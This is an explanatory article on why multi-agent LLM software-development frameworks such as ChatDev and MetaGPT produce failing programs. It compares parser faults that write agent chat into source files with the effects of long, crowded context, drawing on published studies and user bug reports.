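# How multi-agent LLM software-development frameworks fail, and how agents' chat ends up in source files

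## How role-playing agents turn a request into source files

ChatDev and MetaGPT are two open-source systems from 2023 that build software by imitating a small company. A user types a request, such as one for a board game. Several copies of a language model, each with a job title such as chief executive, programmer or tester, then write messages to one another until they have produced a folder of source files. The software often does not do what the user asked. Sometimes the agents' conversation also ends up in the source files, where a sentence of praise or explanation can stop a program from running. Researchers disagree about why these problems occur.

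A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Each call to it starts from the model's training and the text the caller sends, which is called the context. An agent is a language model that ordinary code runs in a loop, with instructions, a record of past messages and usually some tools, such as a way to run programs. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the surrounding code the "harness" in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers and calls the tools. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, it takes agents with job titles through a fixed sequence of steps, an arrangement called a role-playing pipeline. A trace is the full record of one run, with every message, tool call and result.

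Models usually mark code in a message by putting it between two lines of three backticks, which makes a fenced code block. A parser, which is a program with no model in it, extracts the file names and code from the message and writes the files. The message usually also contains agent chatter, such as greetings, explanations, praise, plans, and instructions to other agents. Leaked text is chatter or formatting marks that end up in a file where only code belongs.

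### One request through ChatDev

A group around Tsinghua University released ChatDev in the summer of 2023. *Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023) described the first design, and *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented a revised one. Both follow the waterfall model, in which a project finishes one stage before it starts the next. The stages are design, coding, testing and documentation. Winland's *Use ChatDev ChatChain for agent communication on IBM watsonx.ai* lists the default steps in order: decide what kind of product to build, choose a programming language, write the code, fill in missing parts, review the code, run and repair it, list the packages that the program needs, and write a manual.

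Each conversation has two parties, an instructor who gives orders and an assistant who carries them out. The builders call the whole series of conversations the chat chain. Qian and colleagues print long extracts from a run in which the request is for a game of gomoku, or five in a row. The chief executive and the chief product officer agree on a desktop application. They exchange compliments ("Great! I'm glad we're aligned"), and one of them writes an end marker followed by the words "Desktop Application". The chief executive then discusses the programming language with the chief technology officer. The proposal is Python with Pygame, a toolkit for games, and the closing message consists of the end marker and the word "Python".

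Only that conclusion carries over from the conversation to the next step. The harness writes the next prompt by filling in a template from a shared store that holds the task, the product type, the language, the current code, and later the review comments and test reports. In the gomoku run, Pygame was lost this way. The programmer received "Python" and an instruction to pick a graphics toolkit, and picked tkinter instead.

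In the copy of ChatDev's source code on Hugging Face, a conversation runs for at most ten turns by default and stops early if either agent writes the end marker. Each step has a "reflection" setting that affects how the harness gets the conclusion. With reflection on, if a conversation ended without a marker, the harness sends all of it to a new one-turn chat between the chief executive and a "counselor" and requests only the conclusion. For the product type, the prompt asks for an answer "without any other words". With reflection off, the conclusion is the assistant's last reply, minus anything that precedes a marker. The source code has reflection questions for the product type, the language and the package list, but none for the steps that write or revise code, where the harness takes the programmer's message without condensing it.

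The programmer's message mixes prose and code. In the gomoku run, it starts with a list of planned classes and a sentence announcing the implementation, followed by the code. The whole message goes to the parser. If the parser finds no files, the run stops with an error; otherwise the harness writes the files to disk. GPT Engineer's *Chat Parsing and Self-Execution of Code* describes a parser that does the same job for a single agent. The files' contents depend on the parser's guess about where code begins and ends, which can be wrong.

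After the first draft, the files go through several rounds of changes. The harness looks for lines that contain only "pass", Python's placeholder for unwritten code, and asks the programmer to fill them in. A reviewer then writes its most serious complaint, which the harness copies into the programmer's next prompt. If the programmer's reply contains no fenced block, the harness keeps the old files. In the gomoku run, the reviewer noticed that the functions for finding a winner and checking for a full board were unfinished. Next, the harness runs the program and gives any error report to a tester, which explains it to the programmer. The gomoku program crashed because its main file used an undefined class. A revised file passed the test. When the error is a missing package, ordinary code installs it without any conversation between agents.

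A subtask ends when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. Neither condition requires the program to be correct, and the finished gomoku example still contains an error. Its package list includes tkinter, which comes with Python and can't be downloaded with pip, Python's package installer, so the installation command in the manual would fail.

ChatDev saves the agents' dialogue in the same folder as the software they produce. In Winland's sample run from May 2025, agents using Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model built a website for a bookshop. The resulting folder contained three web pages, a main program, a manual, a package list, the configuration files and a log of everything the agents wrote. Researchers read this log to find out where a run went wrong.

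ChatDev's designers anticipated bad code. They use "hallucination" broadly, for code that is incomplete, lacks a dependency or contains a hidden bug, and they blame it partly on vague instructions. Both versions of the design address this by adding conversation between the agents. In the 2023 version, the agents briefly swap roles so that one can ask which functions are still empty. They then swap back, and the new instruction names those functions. The 2024 version uses a related method called "communicative dehallucination", in which the assistant asks the instructor for missing details, such as the exact name of a package, before writing the code.

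### MetaGPT's documents

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) designed MetaGPT to reduce free conversation between agents. Their paper, *MetaGPT*, warns of "hallucinations caused by idle chatter" and gives the example of a product manager who says hello and an architect who asks about lunch. They argue that unrestricted conversation distorts information as it passes from agent to agent, as in the children's game of whispers. MetaGPT's agents instead follow standard operating procedures, the written routines a firm uses to set who produces what and in which form.

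The agents play five roles. The product manager turns the request into a requirements document with user stories, which are short descriptions of what a user wants to do. The architect uses this document to derive a list of files, the data structures and the interfaces between the parts. The project manager divides the work, the engineer writes the code, and the quality engineer writes tests. Each role has a prescribed format for its output. The agents post their documents to a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the documents its role requires and begins once they have all arrived. The architect, for example, reads the requirements document but needs little from the quality engineer.

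Hong and colleagues also found that agents in their first version missed errors when they only read the code. They added a loop in which the engineer writes tests, runs them and repairs the code, with at most three retries.

MetaGPT still gets its code from a message. The MetaGPT source code on Hugging Face searches the model's reply for a fenced block and extracts its contents, much as ChatDev's parser does. The documents constrain what agents tell each other before programming starts, but they leave the step from message to file largely unchanged. It is also hard to tell from the original experiments how much the documents help, because Hong and colleagues removed roles and the test loop but did not replace the documents with free chat while keeping the rest of the system the same.

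### What the builders reported

In 2023, ChatDev's builders emphasised speed and price. Across 70 requests, a run took just under seven minutes on average and cost about 30 cents. In the 2024 version, they made a claim about quality based on a comparison with MetaGPT and GPT Engineer. All three systems ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT.

The quality score is a product of three numbers. Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholder code left in them. Executability is the share that start and run. Consistency measures how close the code is in meaning to the request, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. For ChatDev the sum is

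0.5600 × 0.8800 × 0.8021 ≈ 0.395,

against 0.152 for MetaGPT. Human judges and GPT-4, a stronger model, also compared finished programs in pairs and preferred ChatDev's more often on average. But no part of the score requires anyone to use the program and see whether it does its job. A gomoku game that starts, has no placeholders and contains plenty of code about boards and stones would score well even if it never recognised a winner.

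Hong and colleagues had already run their own comparison and found the opposite result. They picked seven tasks at random from a set of 70, had people rate each program from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless), and counted the corrections a person had to make by hand.

| Comparison by | Measure | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Quality score, 0 to 1 | 0.395 | 0.152 |
| Qian and colleagues | Tokens per program | 22,949 | 29,279 |
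| Hong and colleagues | Rating by people, 1 to 4 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Hong and colleagues | Corrections by hand | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Hong and colleagues | Tokens per program | 19,292 | 31,255 |

Each team found its own system clearly better. The teams used different tasks and measures, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but they give little basis for ranking the systems. The teams agree only that MetaGPT used more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Hong and colleagues' ratings come closer to measuring whether the software works, but they cover only seven tasks.

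ChatDev also reports results with parts of the system switched off. Removing the job titles and role descriptions from the prompts lowered the quality score from 0.395 to 0.221, mostly because far fewer programs ran. The paper's explanation is that a programmer agent whose role description includes a preference for graphical interfaces writes one, and a reviewer agent told to hunt for bugs finds more of them. Without communicative dehallucination, the score was 0.309. Stopping the chain after the first draft gave 0.251, so the later steps did help overall. But between the step that fills in missing code and the end of testing, the share of programs that ran rose from 74% to 88%, while the share free of placeholders fell from 62.5% to 56%, apparently because some of the repairs put placeholders back.

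Qian and colleagues wrote that people might overestimate what such agents can do. They said the agents tend to implement simple logic, and that a vague request for a Snake game yields a very basic one. Asked for an information system, the agents might fill it with fixed sample values instead of having it query a database. They thought the method better suited to prototypes than to complex real-world software. They also noted that several agents need more time and tokens than one, and that checking large numbers of finished programs by hand was impractical, which partly explains the score they chose.

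All of these figures come from models several generations old, so they are not conclusive evidence of how the same pipelines behave with the models of 2026.

### What became of the design

The two systems are still standard points of reference. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*, Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026) review 114 academic and industrial studies. They cite both systems as examples of the move towards teams of agents, and judge that practical adoption of such teams remains at an early stage. In January 2026 OpenBMB, the open-source initiative behind ChatDev, released *ChatDev 2.0*, a general platform on which users assemble their own groups of agents to produce charts, 3D models or research reports as well as software. The original virtual company continues as a legacy branch of the code and as one of many sample workflows.

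Most current coding agents have also stopped extracting files from conversation and instead write them through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to the harness, with separate fields for the file's path and its contents, so no parser is needed to separate code from the rest of a message. Remarks to a user or another agent belong outside those fields, but a model can still put one in the contents field, and it then becomes part of the file.

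A run fails when the software it delivers does not meet the task's requirements. Leaked text causes some of these failures. An explanatory sentence at the top of a Python file will normally stop the file from running, but the same sentence inside a comment is harmless. A run can also fail with no leaked text in its files, for example by delivering a gomoku game that never declares a winner.

There are several competing explanations for these failures, and each suggests a different repair. The parser, or the format it relies on, may corrupt acceptable code when the agents' chat is turned into files. The context may also fill up with old messages, comments and superseded code until the model loses track of what it should be writing. Some researchers attribute the failures to how the agents are organised, with unclear roles, lost information (Pygame would be a small case) and steps that end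 at the wrong moment. Others think that mistakes are unavoidable and that the real weakness is checking, since a reviewer who only reads code and a test that only starts the program will miss many of them. The most sweeping view is that one capable agent with good tools would do the work better than a team.

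## The view that the fault lies in turning conversation into files

The simplest explanation for leaked text is that the parser fails to separate conversation from code. In a role-playing pipeline, the programmer agent's message contains both. A person can usually tell where the conversation stops, but the parser relies only on a fixed rule about backticks and line breaks. When a message doesn't fit that rule, the parser can write conversation into a file or drop code without producing an error. On this view, the agents may have done nothing wrong, and designers should send conversation and code separately rather than look first to a better model or a better-run team.

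### How a parser goes wrong

The parser in GPT Engineer, the single-agent tool, does the same job as ChatDev's, and its rule is short enough to check by hand. GPT Engineer's *Source code for gpt_engineer.core.chat_to_files* gives it as a regular expression, a formula for the stretches of text that count as a match:

~~~
(\S+)\n\s*```[^\n]*\n(.+?)```
~~~

The first part, `\S+`, matches a run of characters without spaces, which becomes the file name, and `\n` requires a line break right after it. The pattern then allows blank space (`\s*`) before three backticks and the rest of that line (`[^\n]*`), which is normally the name of the programming language. The last part, `.+?`, captures the file's contents, which end at the next three backticks, wherever they are. The parser then strips colons, quotation marks and a few other characters from the name and trims blank space from the contents. It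 stores the result in a table with one entry per file name, so if a name appears twice, the later contents replace the earlier ones.

This works well when the model writes a file name on its own line and then a block containing nothing but code. Small departures upset it, as some invented messages show. Here the model puts a remark inside the block:

~~~
main.py
```python
Sure! Here is the finished game.
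print("Your move")
```
~~~

The parser saves both lines in main.py, and Python stops at the first one with a syntax error. The rule never looks at what is inside the block. The model shares the blame here, because it put the sentence in the wrong place. That isn't true of the next message:

~~~
The file main.py holds the main loop:
```python
print("Your move")
```
~~~

A programmer would save this as main.py, but the parser takes the text before the line break, "loop:", removes the colon, and creates a file called "loop". The code is fine, but a command that starts main.py won't find the file.

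The third message contains a docstring, which is text in triple quotation marks that documents a Python function. This one includes an example with backticks:

~~~
main.py
```python
def first_block(text):
    """Find a block such as
    ```
    x = 1
    ```
    """
    return text.split("`" * 3)[1]
```
To start the program, run main.py
```bash
python main.py
```
~~~

The backticks in the docstring end the block early, so main.py receives only the first two lines of the function. The next set of backticks follows the line "x = 1", so the parser creates a file named "1" and puts the rest of the function in it. In the advice at the bottom, a sentence ending in "main.py" is followed by a fenced block containing a shell command. The parser matches this too and overwrites main.py, which ends up containing only "python main.py". This last mistake would have happened even without the docstring,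 since it needs only a sentence that ends in a file name before a fenced block.

An older version of GPT Engineer deliberately saved chat to a file. According to *Source code for gpt_engineer.chat_to_files*, it saved all the text before the first set of backticks, including any greetings and plans, as README.md, the file that normally explains a project to newcomers. Because the parser added this entry last, it replaced any README the model had written.

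### The rule in ChatDev's family

In the copy of ChatDev on Hugging Face, the parser is part of a component called Codes. AgileCoder, a later role-playing pipeline from a group called FSoft-AI4Code, shares much of ChatDev's code and has a component of the same name. Socket's *agilecoder*, a page that compares successive releases of the package, shows its main pattern:

~~~
(.+?\.\w+)\n```.*?\n(.*?)```
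~~~

This is stricter about names because the text just before the block must end in a dot and an extension, so it can't produce a file called "loop". A sentence ending in "written in Node.js" would still supply a file name. The contents again stop at the next three backticks, so the docstring problem remains.

AgileCoder's parser also guesses where code belongs. If a block contains `__main__`, which Python programs commonly use to mark code that runs at start-up, the parser saves it as main.py, whatever the message called it. Release 0.1.2 extended this to any block that mentions main.py. A helper file with a comment such as "called from main.py" could therefore overwrite the real main program, and the parser would delete any earlier copy of the helper under its own name. If the message gives no name, the parser tries to derive one from the code. If that fails, it overwrites the saved file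 most similar to the block, provided the similarity is above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The parser also skips any block containing "CODE" in capitals, apparently because the prompt uses that word as a placeholder. This could discard a program that defines a constant called ERROR_CODE.

The same release added a check that Python text is syntactically valid before it replaces a saved file. This would have kept the remark in the first invented message out of the file, but any repair in the same block would have been lost too. The check covers only Python. In a web page, a stray sentence usually appears on the screen without breaking anything.

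AgileCoder also has a conversational remedy. The settings of a later release in Socket's *agilecoder* place a "CodeFormatting" step after each revision that follows a review or a test. The step prompts an agent to rearrange the previous answer into the required format without writing new code. The pipeline uses this extra model call only to make a message readable for the parser, and the reply goes through the same kind of parser.

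### What users and developers have seen

Similar faults occur in commercial tools. A user of Antigravity, Google's programming environment, reported in *Extra and unnecessary and bugger text in case of edit code* that when they selected code and pressed "edit", the tool returned it with extra text that caused a format error. The user suspected that nobody had built a parser for code blocks.

*The agent in user mode edits files without accessing them*, a post about the code editor Cursor, describes the reverse case, in which the assistant had no tools for editing files and was only showing code in the chat. It labelled the code blocks with a language and a file path, and the editor apparently treated the labels as instructions to create files, because several appeared on the user's disk. The user avoided this by leaving the paths out. *Cursor fails to write markdown that contains code snippets*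 reports a failure that another customer could reproduce on every machine by asking for a document containing code in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks code with backticks.

These posts show that the fault reaches paying customers and give some idea of what triggers it. They don't show how common it is, because people post when something breaks and nobody counts the edits that went well. The diagnoses are also guesses by users who can't see the product's code.

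First-hand accounts of role-playing agents' chat ending up in generated files are much harder to find. The closest is *CodeForge-MA* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a group of agents built to produce training examples for coding models. A Composer writes a task and its solution, a Reviewer scores them, an Executor compiles and tests the code, and a Curator removes duplicates. The pipeline accepts an example only if the code runs and the score reaches 0.75 after at most three revisions. Early on, the Composer "often embedded explanations inside code blocks", and programs in Go and Rust failed to compile because those languages don't allow stray prose outside a function. Gu and colleagues then required a fixed response format based on JSON, a notation for labelled fields, and report that this eliminated the problem.

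Their account closely matches the interface view, because the same agent in the same role stopped spoiling its code when the format of its answer changed. But they say only that the problem happened "often" and give no figure. They also didn't test the system with and without the format, though they ran that kind of test for most of its other parts. The text that leaked into the code was one agent's explanation, not a whole exchange between a programmer and a reviewer.

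### What has been measured

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, come closest to a count. They gave 699 programming tasks in C to 16 language models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model first had one attempt at each task. In a second setup, a harness compiled the code, sent any error message back to the model and allowed up to five attempts. They prompted the models to supply only code, with no description.

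Their extractor took the text between the first two sets of backticks. If it found none, it treated the whole answer as code. An answer with a correct program and a friendly introduction but no backticks therefore went to the compiler as it was, introduction included. Kjellberg and colleagues call this a "Markdown Error", and it is the same event as leaked text in a pipeline's source file. They sorted the errors on the tasks where the compiler had helped most. On those tasks the number of failed programs fell from 948 to 334, but the fall was uneven:

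| Type of error | Fall once the model saw compiler messages |
|---|---|
| Call to a missing function, or no main function | 86.8% |
| Syntax error | 75.5% |
| No code in the answer | 66.5% |
| Wrong programming language | 43.6% |
| Markdown Error | 35.7% |

Kjellberg and colleagues argue that a compiler's message helps only when it points to the actual fault. For a missing semicolon, the message gives the line and the model can repair it. If the file begins "Here is the program", the compiler reports something like an unknown type called "Here". That is accurate if the file is read as C, but it doesn't mention the missing backticks, so a model that relies on the message will look for a mistake in its C code.

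Markdown Errors made up less than 10% of the failures before the models had compiler feedback and 16% afterwards, or about 53 of the 334 programs that still failed. So the interface fault was a minor cause of failure whose share grew as other failures became less common. Both shares depend on the choice of tasks, and many of the models were very small, so neither figure is a reliable guide to a pipeline built on a strong model.

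The first prompt asked for code only, while the repair prompt asked for the corrected code "in a markdown code block". Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer format instructions rather than compiler feedback. With the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, the share of programs that compiled rose from 18.0% to 97.4%. The model's first and second attempts had almost no text in common, which looks more like a change in the kind of answer than small repairs. The experiment can't separate the effect of the format instructions from that of the compiler feedback.

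A change to the code editor Zed better isolates the effect of the interface, though on a much smaller scale. Zed's agent made a separate model call for the contents of each new file and saved the reply unchanged. The prompt prohibited explanations and backticks, but Syvokon reports in *agent*, a code change from May 2025, that Google's Gemini models strongly tended to add backticks anyway. Their pass rate on one file-creation test was 0%, while the other models passed every time. After Syvokon rewrote the prompt to require backticks and added a parser to remove them, the Gemini models also passed every time. The models hadn't changed, so their programming ability can't explain the difference. However, this was only one test, and Syvokon changed the prompt and the parser together.

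Zed's parser also shows why no rule about backticks works for every message. GPT Engineer ends a file at the first closing backticks, which cuts off code that contains backticks of its own. Zed's parser accepts closing backticks only at the very end of the reply, so backticks in a docstring do no harm. But if the model adds a remark after the code, the parser saves both the closing backticks and the remark. One of Syvokon's tests expects this result for a reply that finishes with "The end", and a comment describes it as a best effort on malformed output. A short extractor from another project on Hugging Face requires the closing backticks to start a line. That would handle the indented example in the docstring above, but it would still cut off a Markdown file with an ordinary code block at the left margin.

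Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, measured how often models produce such ambiguous messages. They wrote 4,179 prompts and tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In the main part of the test, 38.0% of the answers had acceptable content but broken or unsafe block boundaries. The published Markdown standard provides a way to avoid the ambiguity by letting an outer block use four backticks when the text inside it uses three.

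That number is not an everyday failure rate, because a third of the main prompts instructed the model to wrap its entire answer in a block. This is the hardest case, and 95.5% of those answers failed. When models were told to leave the answer unwrapped and complied, 8.1% of answers failed. Without any instruction, models wrapped the whole answer 36.9% of the time. The check for acceptable content was also light, covering things like headings and whether the answer had a code block in the right language.

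The follow-up tests support the idea that the marks cause much of the trouble. Using tildes for the outer block, so that the inner and outer marks differed, raised the share of sound answers from 7.2% to 37.0%. Telling models to use at least four backticks outside reduced the average failure rate from 96% to 65%. Most answers still failed with either change, so better instructions help but don't solve the problem.

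Python's docstrings have the same weakness, because the same three quotation marks open and close them. Lee and Kang asked for docstrings that contained triple quotation marks as text. The small models produced valid Python 97.8% of the time, but the group with the largest models did so only 31.7% of the time, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed every time. Every model produced valid JSON in every test, which Lee and Kang credit to JSON's use of different opening and closing brackets. However, their JSON tests varied only how deeply the brackets were nested. No model had to put a long program, full of quotation marks and line breaks, into a single JSON field, as an agent must when it sends a source file as JSON.

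### How a leak spreads to the next agent

When chat ends up in a source file, the error may go no further in a single-agent tool, but a role-playing pipeline puts the file into the next agent's prompt as the current code. Nothing in the prompt marks the stray sentence as chat, so a reviewer receives, for example, "Sure! Here is the finished game." as the first line of main.py.

The reviewer may well detect the stray sentence of chat in the file, but it reports only the most serious problem in each round, and it can easily rank an unfinished function higher. The programmer then receives that complaint along with the file. If it returns the whole file with the requested repair, it may copy the stray sentence too. Each copy makes the sentence look more like a deliberate part of the program.

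The run check should catch this, but it misses syntax errors in main.py. In the Hugging Face copy of ChatDev, the harness starts main.py, waits three seconds and searches the error output for the word "Traceback". Python prints that word when a running program fails or when a file it imports contains a syntax error, but not when the syntax error is in the file Python was told to start. The tester therefore gets a report if the sentence is in a helper file. If it is in main.py, the program can't start, but the check still returns "The software run successfully without errors."

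Stray backticks can do more damage on the second pass than on the first. Suppose a parser like Zed's has saved a file that ends with three backticks and a closing remark. The next agent adds a function at the bottom and returns the whole file in a new code block. A parser like GPT Engineer's would end the file at the old backticks and discard the new function, which would then appear in the log but not in the file.

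Kjellberg and colleagues' repair loop has the same structure with one agent. When an answer has no backticks, the harness inserts all of it into the next prompt as "this program", so the model receives its own introductory text labelled as C code. This may be another reason Markdown Errors persisted. The mechanism is clear from the code, but none of these studies counts how often a leak survives from one step to the next.

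### Separate fields, and what they leave unsolved

The obvious remedy is to give talk and code separate places. A schema is a written rule for the fields that an answer must have. One for a programmer agent might require a note to colleagues, a file path and the file's contents:

~~~
{"note": "Here is the finished game.",
 "path": "main.py",
 "content": "print(\"Your move\")"}
~~~

The harness writes only the "content" field to disk. The invented messages that GPT Engineer's parser mishandled would cause no trouble in this form. The file name has its own field, so the end of a sentence can't be mistaken for a file name. Backticks in a docstring don't end the field, because JSON ends a text field only at a quotation mark that isn't escaped with a backslash. Advice about starting the program goes into the note instead of the file.

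Gu and colleagues use the same idea for repairing faulty programs. Their model has to name the faulty lines, explain the correction and then give the repaired function, each as a separate part. The harness removes the first two parts before testing, so none of the explanation reaches the code. In their smaller model, dropping this scheme lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 31.0% to 29.7%. The difference is small, and some of it may come from the extra reasoning about the bug. MetaGPT's engineer is told to answer in JSON when deciding whether any work remains, as the code on Hugging Face shows, but it still gives the source code in a fenced block.

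Tool calls, which are schemas with an action attached, change where failures occur. A message with misplaced backticks usually still produces a file, though perhaps the wrong one, whereas a malformed tool call usually produces nothing. Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) examined this in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, where agents had to install a program-analysis tool and run it on a real project. They combined four agent designs with four models and sorted 182 failed runs by cause, sometimes assigning more than one. In 42 of them, the model's output could not be read as a valid tool call. Most of these cases involved DeepSeek-V3.2, which frequently returned empty replies. The harness counted each reply as a turn, so the agent used up its turns without doing anything.

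That is nearly a quarter of the failed runs, so structured output has drawbacks of its own. But an empty reply is a different fault from a badly formatted one, and a lost turn is easier to fix than a file that looks finished but contains the wrong text, because the harness can detect immediately that there is no valid call and ask again.

Bouzenia and colleagues' own agent takes the separation further, because they found that weaker models struggle to reason and format a command in the same reply. One model call reasons in free prose and proposes the next step. A second call extracts the first concrete action and formats it as JSON for the relevant tool. On average across the four models, this agent completed 79% of its tasks, against 57% for the best of the others. It also worked in fixed stages, shortened long error logs and used another model call to check its results. The researchers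 tested removing each of those features, but not merging the two calls, so the benefit of separating talk from action remains unmeasured.

Putting code into JSON also creates another form of the nested-marks problem. In *Rovo-Agent failing to create files and write code to file*, users of Atlassian's Rovo assistant describe an agent that could write simple files but failed on complex ones. One suspected that JSON examples inside the file caused the failure, since the file itself had to be sent inside JSON. Another avoided the error by forbidding JSON and having the agent write the file in steps.

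A schema can require a field called "content", but it can't ensure that the text in the field is code. Lee and Kang list a 2026 bug report about Microsoft's VS Code in which even the dedicated file-creation tool added extra backticks around the contents when the file included Markdown code blocks. Zed's developers test whether the agent can create an empty file, and a comment on the test shows that they were guarding against a model writing its thoughts into the file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Gemini models passed that test every time in May 2025.

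Even so, Zed's prompt later needed more rules. In *Adjust tool call descriptions to address #34466*, Feldman added a list of things that must not appear in the output, including the file's path, explanatory text and nested code blocks. The ban on nested code blocks conflicts with legitimate requests for a README, which often needs them to show how to install a program.

The interface view best explains cases where the model wrote good code and the harness mishandled it. In those cases, separate fields for chat and code remove most of the guesswork about what belongs in the file. They help much less when the model itself writes a remark into the code field, which may be more likely when its context is full of other agents' remarks.

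## The view that the fault lies in long and crowded context

Another explanation is that the programmer agent's context is too long and crowded. Late in a run, the instruction to put only code in a source file takes up a line or two among chat, reports and old drafts. On this view, the agent will sometimes write more chat or repeat mistakes from the old drafts. A better parser wouldn't help much, because the text is already wrong when the parser receives it. Designers should instead give the agent less to read.

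### How the context grows

Take an invented run in which the user's description is 2,000 tokens long and includes a 60-token rule that files may contain only code. The agents exchange 20 messages of 500 tokens each, and every message comes with a full copy of the 3,000-token program. If the harness removes nothing, the context ends up at

2,000 + 20 × 500 + 20 × 3,000 = 72,000 tokens.

The format rule makes up 1.1% of the context after the first message and 0.08% at the end. By then, copies of the program account for five-sixths of the context, and as many as 19 of the 20 are out of date. These shares are only a rough guide, because models don't give every token equal weight.

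ChatDev keeps its prompts far smaller than this. In *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of several pipelines on web applications, ChatDev running on GPT-4o used an average of 53,912 prompt tokens per project over 15.7 turns, or about 3,400 per turn. This is consistent with a harness that passes on conclusions and the current code but drops most of the conversation. A 60-token rule would be nearly 2% of such a prompt. The arithmetic applies best to systems that keep the whole dialogue, and it can't by itself explain leaked text in ChatDev.

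Crowding could damage a file in four ways:

- The rule about what belongs in a file carries too little weight against everything else in the context.
- The model continues the style of the dialogue, so a file opens with a friendly remark because the last twenty messages did.
- Old and new versions of a file sit side by side, and the model mixes them or goes back to the wrong one.
- An agent guesses a missing detail early on, and the agents later treat the guess as a requirement.

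A long context would directly put chat into a file only if other text outweighed the format rule or the model copied the chat's style. Conflicting versions of the code and early guesses would mostly produce code that runs badly or does the wrong thing. Researchers have most thoroughly tested whether early guesses persist. They have some evidence on old code, but little on format rules and style.

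### Length on its own

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a long prompt hurts a model's performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays between the facts at the start and the question at the end. In a separate check, the model had to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those questions was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

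Distraction was not the only cause, because performance still fell when Du and colleagues used blank space as filler, and even when they hid the filler from the model so that only the distance between the facts and the question had grown. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's score on HumanEval, a set of small Python programming tasks, dropped from 57.3% to 7.3%.

Scores fell much less for larger models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's score on the coding tasks fell by 3.1 points, Claude's by 4.8 and Gemini's by 1.8. The published table gives identical numbers for Claude on an arithmetic task, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

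These tests measured whether the code worked, not whether a model told to write only code still does so after thousands of tokens of chat. The closest observation comes from ChatDev's end markers. Liu and colleagues found that models choosing a programming language often put "Finish" after the marker instead of the language's name, and the conversation continued. In code review, every model reached the maximum number of turns, because even stray white space around the marker kept the harness from recognising it.

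Liu and colleagues suspect that a long history interferes with the instruction. But the agents choose the programming language in the second step of the chain, before any code exists, so a long context is unlikely to cause the failure there. A harness that accepts only one exact string contributes at least as much.

### Early guesses that persist

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) describes an experiment in which complete instructions were split into pieces and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, and gives the numbers later. The experiment covered 15 models, 600 instructions and six kinds of task, including Python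 programming, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Models scored 39% lower on average when an instruction was split into pieces and spread over a conversation than when they received it all at once. Models given all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces doesn't explain the drop. On the programming tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 96.6 with the complete instruction, 88.7 with the pieces in one message and 72.6 with the pieces spread over a conversation. Length can't explain much of the drop either, because in a smaller test GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both became much less reliable when the instruction came in only two pieces.

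Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the loss to models answering too soon. A model fills gaps in the instructions with guesses, writes a full solution and then builds on it when later messages supply the real requirements. On programming and mathematics, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The experiment didn't control when a model answered, so other differences between the conversations may account for part of that gap. The programs also contain traces of earlier attempts. Correct programs averaged 850 characters when the instruction was given in pieces, compared with 668 when it was given all at once.

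This only partly matches a role-playing pipeline. In ChatDev, the user states the whole request at the start, but the programmer agent receives review comments and test reports only after writing a full draft.

Newer models still have the problem. In a September 2026 study, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the piecemeal test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five scored lower than they did with complete instructions, with drops ranging from 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

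Li and colleagues then replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, the final answers improved by 2.7 points on average. To separate the effect of the replies' content from that of their length, they also tested 264 conversations with the word repeated until it matched the length of the original reply. In these conversations, short replacements raised the score by 6.9 points and full-length ones by 6.8, so the harm came from the content of the earlier replies and almost none of it from their length.

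Blanking the earlier replies had the opposite effect on the coding tasks. It lowered scores by 13.3 points, probably because the model lost a draft it could have corrected. A coding agent's history can therefore contain both a mistake and the material needed to fix it.

### Old code and old habits

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for such carry-over in real conversations. In one, a user had code for UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and asked to use a different method, t-SNE. The model kept a distance setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the model's earlier reply, the new code was correct.

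To see how common this is, the experimenters had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written in 150 conversations. It flagged 14.3% of them. Of these, 39 held on to an earlier plan or style despite a new instruction, 30 wrongly reused old code, and 27 repeated a false fact. They then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated these 96 replies, and none showed the problem.

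That makes length alone an unlikely cause, but the result is partly built into the test, since a model can't reuse code that is no longer there. The retest also left out six replies that had repeated wordy reasoning or other habits of style, which are the cases closest to leaked text. In one of the other examples, the reverse of a leak occurred when a user asked the small model Qwen3-4B to reflect on a piece of code and it wrote another version of the code instead of a comment. Earlier text does affect the form of an answer, but Huang and colleagues didn't test whether chat causes models to write prose into a source file.

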